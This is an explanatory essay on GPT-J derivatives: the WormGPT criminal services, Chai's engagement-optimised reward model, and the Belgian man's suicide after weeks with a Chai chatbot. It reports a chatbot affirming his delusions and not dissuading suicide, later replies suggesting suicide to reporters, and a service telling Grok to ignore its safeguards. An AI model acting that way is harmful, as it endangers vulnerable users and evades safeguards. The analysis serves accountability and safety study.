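Kilcher also announced that training on 4chan had made the model more truthful, because it beat GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA. Kurenkov had a more likely explanation. On the multiple-choice version, GPT-J and GPT-3 score below chance because they choose popular falsehoods. If further training makes a model forget some of these falsehoods and answer more randomly, its score rises towards chance, and GPT-4chan's score was still below chance. On the version where models write their own answers, GPT-4chan may have gained from irrelevant replies, which count as truthful.

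A later remake, frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, uses the newer open model Qwen 2.5 instead of GPT-J. Its developers grant access only to researchers and safety teams whose credentials they can verify, much as Oakden-Rayner had proposed.

### WormGPT

GPT-J's part in WormGPT is harder to establish. A seller on Hack Forums, a marketplace for hacking tools, announced the service in March 2023 and released it in June as an alternative to ChatGPT for "all sorts of illegal stuff". It became widely known in July through *WormGPT* (Kelley, 2023), a report for the security firm SlashNext. SlashNext had asked the service for an email pressing an account manager to pay a false invoice, and found the result persuasive. The report, now online as Varonis' *WormGPT*, describes the service as based on GPT-J but does not explain how SlashNext knew.

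WormGPT's developer, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, told Krebs on Security (2023), a cybercrime news site, that the service had used GPT-J since its launch. He said it had about 200 paying customers but would not discuss where its models came from. In *Hype vs. Reality*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, Sancho and Ciancaglini judged that WormGPT was most likely the only real custom model on Hack Forums. Most of the rivals that appeared that summer were probably just ChatGPT with a different interface. However, Sancho and Ciancaglini relied on the Krebs interview for the link to GPT-J and did not know what text the developer had used for fine-tuning.

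The claim therefore rests largely on the word of the developer, who was selling the product. It is plausible, since GPT-J was free and did not refuse requests, but none of these accounts includes an examination of the weights. The service was probably not very capable. GPT-J was poor at programming, and the developer said that WormGPT was no different from other uncensored models or from ChatGPT with its restrictions bypassed. Sancho and Ciancaglini found that criminals mostly used ChatGPT itself and had little need for a separate model.

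The developer told Krebs on Security that he had begun to block some subjects, including ransomware and financial crime. In late July he was still assuring forum users that the service would write malware. He stopped selling it on 8 August, the day the interview appeared, and blamed bad publicity.

Other sellers used the name for tools that did not run on GPT-J. In 2025 the security firm Cato Networks examined two later versions, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The other passed its customers' requests to xAI's commercial model Grok, with instructions to ignore Grok's safeguards, so its seller did not need open weights. In September 2026 the security firm Sophos found another such service, Luciferus, on sale by subscription at a hacking forum, according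 to Markovic's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (2026).

### How Chai chose its replies

Chai is an app whose users talk to invented characters, such as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. The Belgian man used it in the weeks before his death. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, March 2023) describes how the company behind Chai got people to talk for longer and come back more often.

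Chai used lit-6B as its chatbot. Chai's researchers had found that training on ordinary conversations made replies bland, while training on novels and scripts made them more captivating. Each time a user writes, the chatbot generates four candidate replies, which differ because it picks tokens partly at random. A much smaller reward model scores them, and the app sends the highest-scoring one. This procedure is called best-of-N selection, with N = 4 here. Chai built its reward models from GPT-2, in sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

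A reward model learns from labelled examples. Chai had logged 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a reply from the chatbot, and took the labels from what users did next, so it did not have to pay people to judge replies. The first label depends on whether the user kept talking. In a conversation with T replies, reply number i gets

y = 1 if i ≤ T − K, and y = 0 otherwise.

The last K replies before the user left therefore count as failures, and K = 2 worked best. The second label is 0 if the user pressed the button for another answer and 1 otherwise. A combined label is 1 only when the other two are both 1.

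In this invented example, a user complains about a bad day at work, and K is 2:

| Reply | What the user does | Kept talking | No retry | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks what happened | Explains | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Changes the subject to football | Asks for another answer, then continues | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Asks how the boss reacted | Explains | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Suggests sleep and a call to a friend | Thanks the chatbot | 0 | 1 | 0 |
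| 5. Says good night | Leaves | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The fourth reply may have been the most useful of the five. The user took the advice and left, so it counts as a failure under the combined label, as does the remark about football.

After training, the reward model estimates the probability that a new reply would earn a 1. Suppose another user writes at two in the morning that he can't sleep. The reward model gives 0.44 to a reply that tells him to put the phone away, 0.52 to a joke, 0.67 to a question about what is worrying him, and 0.71 to a plea not to leave the character alone. The app sends the plea because it has the highest score, though the score doesn't account for which reply would be best for him. These numbers are invented too, and with other training data the question might have scored highest.

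Selection changes how often users see a kind of reply, not what the chatbot is able to write. If a share p of lit-6B's replies are of some kind, the chance that at least one of four candidates is of that kind is

1 − (1 − p)⁴

For p = 10%, this is about 34%, so a reward model that always preferred such replies would make them more than three times as common.

Chai's founders also spoke of RLHF, which would change the chatbot's own weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Irvine and colleagues used only selection and left RLHF for later work. With either method, the labels determine which replies the system favours.

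They tested the system on Chai's users, assigning people at random to a version with a reward model or one without. In short tests, usually of twelve hours, a reward model trained on 12 million rows to predict whether the user would keep talking made conversations 50.9% longer (±1.7). The same amount of data on retries made them 20.6% longer. A further test followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days, with the smallest reward model. Its results are changes relative to the group without one:

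| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Requests for another answer | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| User does not ask for another answer | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

Retention is the share of new users who were still using the app on the thirtieth day. If 100 of 1,000 new users would have stayed without a reward model, a 30.3% increase means about 130 stayed when one was used. The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least, so a long conversation is an imperfect sign that someone will return.

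Raising the number of candidate replies from 4 to 16 also lengthened conversations by nearly 14%, but it quadrupled the cost of generating replies, and an extra second's wait shortened conversations by 3%, so Chai kept to four. Extra data helped more than a bigger reward model. Ten times as many rows added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while ten times as many parameters added about 5. In another test, users stayed 16% longer with Pygmalion-6B than with lit-6B when neither had a reward model. Adding a reward model to lit-6B gave a gain of 37%, and Pygmalion-6B with a reward model reached 54%.

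Chai assigned large groups at random, so the reward models very likely caused these increases. Still, the paper is a company's account of its own product, and it appears unfinished. Placeholders such as "X%" remain in the text, and the abstract gives an increase in conversation length of up to 70%, while the largest stated in the results is 54%.

All the tests measured continued use or approval of single replies, not the user's wellbeing. Irvine and colleagues assume that people who talk for longer and return are enjoying themselves. That is probably true of many users, but someone growing dependent on a chatbot or becoming ill may behave in the same way. They did not ask users about their mood, sleep or friendships. The closest measure was a rating of one to four stars, which the app requested for 5% of replies. The paper also does not describe any refusal training or moderation layer.

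The length tests also leave out the longest conversations, and with them the users who talked to a character most. Of the 531,044 conversations Chai recorded on 25 October 2022, half had ten messages or fewer, but about 6,400 (1.2%) had more than 500, and about 500 had more than 5,000. A few conversations of that size can distort an average, so Irvine and colleagues counted only those with up to 100 messages.

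## The Belgian suicide and the question of responsibility

Chai's tests of conversation length left out the longest conversations, and so probably left out users like the Belgian man whom the newspaper La Libre called Pierre. For six weeks he wrote to a Chai character named Eliza, morning and night, and then took his own life. The fullest account, La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (28 March 2023), draws on a two-hour interview with his widow, whom the newspaper called Claire, and on the conversations the family found on his computer and phone.

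Some early reports named the wrong product. La Libre's introduction mentions "ChatGPT technology". The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023) has the same error in its headline, but its text correctly names GPT-J. Chai's founders confirmed that their model was derived from GPT-J, and OpenAI had no part in it.

### Six weeks with Eliza

Pierre was in his thirties, worked as a health researcher and had two young children. About two years before his death, disappointed with the results of his latest publication, he set aside his doctorate and began to read about climate change. Claire said the subject became an obsession. He withdrew from his family, stopped believing that people could solve the problem, and put his hopes in artificial intelligence and in God.

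His first conversations with Eliza were about overpopulation, the limits of economic growth and what technology could do. La Libre found that the chatbot almost always went along with his reasoning, never contradicted him and seemed to feed his worries. Later, when he worried about his wife and children, it answered that they were dead. It claimed that he loved Eliza more than Claire, and that he and Eliza would live together in paradise. According to Claire, he proposed to sacrifice himself if Eliza would look after the planet and save humanity. He told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts, and it did not try to dissuade him, as Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven* (2023) also notes.

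Mieke De Ketelaere, an AI expert at Vlerick Business School who had put the family in touch with La Libre, suspected that a person had written some of the chatbot's messages. In an interview with Lovens (2023), *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, she pointed to exclamations and casual remarks such as "Work sucks", and concluded that somebody was amusing himself at Pierre's expense. That is speculation, and her own research counts against it. She had found that Chai's rules barred the creators of characters from typing replies live, though they could supply samples of human dialogue for the chatbot to imitate. A model tuned on novels can also produce exclamations without human help.

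Someone may still have shaped Eliza in advance. According to Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023), Chai's users could write a character's first message, give it facts to remember and add a prompt to steer its conversations. The app's default character was named Eliza, but users had made other Elizas with different personalities, and none of the reports establishes which one Pierre used.

### The evidence on cause

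Claire was convinced that her husband would still be alive without the chatbot, and the psychiatrist he saw occasionally thought so too. Unlike outside commentators, both knew him, but they formed this view after his death, and La Libre does not mention whether the psychiatrist had read the conversations.

The logs are better evidence because they date from the time. They show a chatbot agreeing with a man whose beliefs were increasingly detached from reality, and continuing as before when he wrote about suicide. They also contain a reference to an earlier suicidal episode, which Pierre connected with something he had taken as a sign from Eliza, so the character was already part of his thinking about death by then.

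But Pierre's troubles began long before the six weeks. His anxiety about the climate had been growing for two years, and he had gone through a difficult period about a year before he found the app. Claire had also pressed him to go to a hospital emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit him or prescribe treatment. He was therefore at some risk even without Eliza, and a doctor who met him in person had also missed the danger. His heavy use of the app could have been a symptom, since a man who is becoming ill may withdraw from his family and type to a chatbot all day. The illness and the heavy use could also have made each other worse.

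Tim Verheyden, a journalist at the Flemish public broadcaster VRT, made the most careful objection in *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?* (2023). VRT and the magazine Knack had known of the case for weeks but could not assess it objectively. Before a planned interview with Claire, VRT asked the family's intermediary whether Pierre had been ill before he found Eliza, whether he might have had a psychosis, and whether he was taking medication that affects behaviour. The intermediary dismissed the questions as intrusive and sensational, and VRT dropped the interview. Verheyden also noted that La Libre had printed only a very small part of the conversations. He thought the extract showed at most that the chatbot did not stop Pierre, and that a direct link to the suicide remained hard to prove.

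None of these reports mentions an official inquiry or a court case. They support a narrower claim than Claire's: a man in crisis relied for six weeks on a product that confirmed his delusions and never directed him to help. That probably made him worse, but one man's history cannot show whether he would have lived without it.

It is also unclear which of Chai's methods produced the replies Pierre read. In a timeline on its website, Chai dates the launch of its best-of-four reward model to March 2023. Pierre had died a few weeks before La Libre's report appeared at the end of that month, so most of his conversations probably came before the launch. But Chai had tested reward models on some users earlier, and he could have been one of them. The tuning on fiction is a likelier influence, because it was part of the chatbot whether or not a reward model was in use.

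### Journalists try the app

Two newsrooms tested Chai themselves. For De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023), reporters created a character, pretended to be depressed and told it about their negative feelings. A few of its replies were meant to cheer them up, but moments later it suggested suicide. The app showed no alert and did not refer them to a helpline, though most social networks would have. It did have a filter for sexually explicit text, which users could turn off.

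De Standaard sent a screenshot to Thomas Rialan, one of Chai's founders, who replied that the company was a very small team and had never meant to hurt anyone. A few days later he sent a screenshot of a new warning, which Chai had introduced that Monday, probably 27 March. When a user mentioned suicide, the app now showed a message about where to find help. William Beauchamp, Rialan's co-founder, told Vice that the team had "worked around the clock" on the feature from the moment it heard of the death.

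Vice then tried the app with the warning in place. Beauchamp had described the warning as a helpful text underneath the conversation, like those on Twitter and Instagram. Such a text does not change the chatbot's reply. Beauchamp had also supplied a picture in which a character, asked what it thought of suicide, gave a hotline number. But when Vice's reporters explicitly asked for help to die, the chatbot still gave them dangerous practical information.

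Both tests showed that the app could produce such replies in March 2023, and that Chai's first remedy did not prevent them. But the tests were small and the reporters steered the conversations, so the results do not show how often ordinary users received such replies, or what Eliza wrote to Pierre.

### Chai's two safety papers

Within weeks, Chai's researchers published *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023), a study of whether safer chatbots drive users away. They assigned groups of new users to five versions of the chatbot and counted how many came back after 30 days. They started from lit-6B, the version of GPT-J tuned on fiction, and tuned it further on "safer literature". They then trained that model on users' corrections to the chatbot's replies, using either all the corrections or only those that passed a safety filter. The fifth version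 combined training on all the corrections with a moderation layer.

| Version | Safety score | 30-day retention, relative to lit-6B |
|---|---|---|
| lit-6B | 50.5% | – |
| Tuned on safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Then trained on safe corrections | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Or trained on all corrections | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| All corrections, with a moderation layer | 62.2% | +34.5% |

The results for the moderation layer are encouraging. The last two versions had the same training, and the one with the layer kept about 5% more of its users, so blocking unsafe text did not seem to drive users away from Chai. The comparison of training data is less encouraging, since the model trained on all corrections kept more users than the one trained only on safe ones. However, it also had more data to learn from, which may explain the difference.

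Lu and colleagues placed the ideal level of safety for retention between 62.2% and 70.2%. The data cannot support that, because the versions with those two scores differed in training as well as safety. The paper also gives no group sizes or margins of error. The margins in Chai's earlier retention tests were around 4.5 points either way, so some of the smaller gaps in the table could be due to chance.

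The researchers used OpenAI's moderation tool to pick out the safe corrections. They list its categories as hate, threats, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, violence and graphic violence, and do not mention self-harm. They include self-harm among the same tool's categories in their next paper, so the omission could be a writing error. If it was not, the filter would have let through a correction that encouraged suicide, as long as the text was not hateful, sexual or violent.

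The safety score came from a second program, a classifier that estimates the probability p that a reply r is unsafe. Over N = 10,000 replies, the score is

S = 1 − (1/N) · [p(r₁) + p(r₂) + … + p(r_N)]

The formula takes each reply as input without the message before it. If a user writes that he has stopped seeing his friends because only Eliza understands him, and the chatbot answers, "I'm so glad you have me," the classifier would very likely rate the reply as safe because its wording is kind. It could do the same with a reply that gently agrees with a suicidal plan.

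The second paper came out in June. Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework*, describe several precautions. Before releasing a new character, Chai fed it thousands of logged conversations, ran a safety classifier on its answers and discarded the character if too many were bad. The company also kept records of all conversations and reviewed some of them. To show progress, the researchers used a single number, the share of all words in a day's conversations that appear on a list V of unsafe words:

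s = (1/N) · (number of the N words that are in V)

This list did cover self-harm, along with hate speech, sex and violence. The share fell after updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023, and Lu and colleagues concluded that the model was safe to deploy.

A word count cannot distinguish a threat from an offer of help. A reply that urges a user not to kill himself and gives a helpline number may contain a listed word, which would make the app look less safe. The invented reply above contains no listed words. Rare events also barely change the measure. Chai had about two million conversations a day, averaging 500 words each, or about a billion words in total. If a thousand of those conversations turned to suicide and each contained ten listed words, they would raise the share of listed words by 0.001 percentage points. Neither measure tracks individual users from day to day, so neither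 would detect six weeks of growing dependence. Neither paper mentions Pierre or any system for referring users to help.

### Who controlled what

Rialan accepted responsibility on Chai's behalf. "It wouldn't be accurate to blame EleutherAI's model for this tragic story," he told Vice, because Chai had done all the work of making the chatbot more emotional, fun and engaging. Commenters on an online forum blamed both organisations for releasing models without ChatGPT's safeguards. One commenter wanted EleutherAI to say publicly whether the benefits of its release outweighed the harm. On the talk page of Wikipedia's article, EleutherAI's Stella Biderman disputed that the case was a criticism of EleutherAI.

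Rialan's statement carries some weight because it went against his company's interest, and the facts about who controlled the chatbot largely support it. Chai chose a model tuned on fiction, where a character may say anything, and offered it to the public under the slogan "Chat with AI friends". It decided how to train the chatbot further, held the records of the conversations and could change the app at any time. The new warning appeared within days of De Standaard's screenshot, so there had been no technical obstacle to adding it earlier. Chai was a small company, as Rialan said, but it claimed five million users and charged €14 a month for unlimited use.

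Once Chai had downloaded the model, EleutherAI could not see what Chai's users wrote or add a warning to the app. Before the release, it could have tried to train the model to refuse harmful requests, but Chai's further tuning might have undone that. EleutherAI had recommended in the early model card that a person filter the model's output. Biderman is therefore right that the failures in the app were not EleutherAI's. The forum critics still have a point about the release itself, because EleutherAI's case for it did not address carelessly built products, even though companion chatbots were not an unusual idea in 2021.

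Belgian officials and academics were more concerned with rules. Mathieu Michel, the state secretary for digitalisation, met the family and called the death "a serious precedent". He wanted to establish who was responsible and said content publishers could not use technology to escape their obligations. This principle fits Chai much better than EleutherAI. Michel also set up a working group to propose changes to the AI Act, which the European Union was then drafting. Pierre Dewitte, a researcher at KU Leuven, told the newspaper Le Soir that the conversations showed extremely strong emotional dependence and a lack of protection against the chatbot's dangers.

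De Ketelaere made the most specific demands. She wanted companies to test chatbots on people before launch, as drug makers test medicines, and thought that Eliza should have stopped or warned Pierre as soon as the word suicide came up. She also asked the EU to move chatbots from the "acceptable" class of risk to the "high" or "unacceptable" one. The EU's 2024 law did not do this for companion chatbots in general. It requires providers to make clear to users that they are talking to a machine, and it bans manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm. Pierre knew that Eliza was a chatbot, and had told his wife so, which suggests that disclosure alone would not have helped him much.

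### Chai since 2023

Chai continued to train its models for engagement. According to its timeline, in May 2023 it deployed a model optimised by reinforcement learning to "decrease the probability a chat session ends". The company was now changing the chatbot's weights as well as selecting among its replies. It is unclear when Chai stopped using GPT-J in the app. Its timeline dates a new 13-billion-parameter model, trained from scratch, to April 2023, but its researchers wrote in the June paper that every deployed chatbot still used GPT-J. By December 2025 the app was running models with 235 billion parameters, and Chai reported that they had raised screen time and revenue by 25%.

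Two years after Pierre's death, the US senators Alex Padilla and Peter Welch wrote to Beauchamp in a letter dated 2 April 2025 and published by Senator Padilla's office (2025). They asked what safety measures Chai had introduced and when, what data it trained on, who made decisions about safety and with how many staff, and how it looked after the people who had to read disturbing material. They set no deadline, and Chai's press releases of February and July 2026 do not mention a reply. In December 2025, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), state and territorial attorneys general wrote to Chai and twelve other companies to demand safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, with commitments by 16 January.

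Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, can compel answers, as it explains in *Responses to transparency notices*. In March 2026, it published Chai's answers for July to September 2025 in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. Chai had the equivalent of 6.5 people working on safety, including engineers who spent at most 40% of their time on it. It took no action against users it found to be under its minimum age. eSafety also concluded that Chai did not direct users to support when it detected self-harm in their messages.

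That last finding is hard to reconcile with the warning of March 2023, and with another of Chai's answers. Chai told eSafety that when its classifier flagged a message about self-harm, a different model took over and supplied "resources and de-escalation". Those resources may not have included a referral, or the older warning may no longer have been in use. eSafety did not test any of the companies' claims. Chai later told eSafety that since 8 March 2026 users in Australia had needed a subscription to chat.

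In a February 2026 press release, Chai (2026) announced a classifier that scans conversations in real time for signs of suicidal thoughts, and wrote that its AI should point users who show them to helplines, professionals, friends or family. A system that works as described would address much of De Ketelaere's complaint. Chai published no results for the system, and it referred readers who wanted its "comprehensive methodology" to the June 2023 paper with the word count.

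By July the company reported more than $100 million in yearly revenue and a staff of about 15. Chai (2026) said that month that the app was in Apple's App Store review and that Beauchamp believed the new version was its safest yet. In the announcement, which Chai issued in the form of an interview, Beauchamp described a new "AI governance system" that the whole team had finished in a twelve-hour Saturday at the office, but did not explain what it does. Apple reviews every new version of an app before putting it on sale, so the review may have been routine, but Apple may also have had a particular objection. No independent report of the review or its outcome appears to exist.
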